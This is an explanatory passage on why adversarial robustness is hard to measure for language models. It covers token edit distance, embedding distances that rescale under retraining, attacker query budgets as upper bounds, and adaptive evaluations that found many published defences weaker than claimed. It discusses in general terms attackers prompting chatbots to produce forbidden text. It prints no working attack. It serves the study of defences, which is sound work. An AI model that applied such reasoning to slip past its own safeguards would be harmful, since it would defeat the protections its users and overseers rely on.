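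### Why text has no agreed distance

The difficulty is greater for language models. A prompt, the text a user gives the model, consists of separate tokens, which are words or pieces of words. There is no small step from one token to another. The number of changed tokens can serve as a distance, but it doesn't track changes in meaning. Adding the single token "not" to an instruction reverses it, while rewording the whole instruction may leave its meaning unchanged.

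There may also be no original input to measure from. An attacker who wants a chatbot to produce forbidden text can write any prompt, and doesn't need to stay close to a harmless one. There is also no single correct label, because deciding whether a reply counts as a failure requires judging its content, and judges may disagree.

Exact measurement is still possible for narrow tasks. For a spam filter, a tester could list four acceptable synonyms for each of ten words in a message and find the fewest substitutions that change the filter's classification. There are 5¹⁰ versions of the message, just under ten million, so a program could check them all. The result would not cover substitutions missing from the list.

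An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a piece of text. The L2 distance between two embeddings can be calculated as it is for pixels, but it measures how differently one particular model represents two texts, so a defence that retrains the model can change the scale. If training doubles every embedding and halves the weights that act on them, all the distances double while the model's answers stay exactly the same. The measured gain would be 2, even though the model would be no safer. An attack on embeddings can also end at a list of numbers that no actual text produces.

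An attacker's effort can be measured by the number of queries, the computing time or the money spent before an attack succeeds. This helps to judge whether an attack is practical, but it does not measure the distance to the nearest failure. The effort that any known attack requires is also only an upper bound on the least effort needed. If a defence raises the number of queries needed from 100 to 10,000, a new attack that needs 50 queries with or without the defence removes the whole gain.

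Adaptive evaluations in 2025 and 2026 found that many published defences for language models were much weaker than their original tests had suggested.
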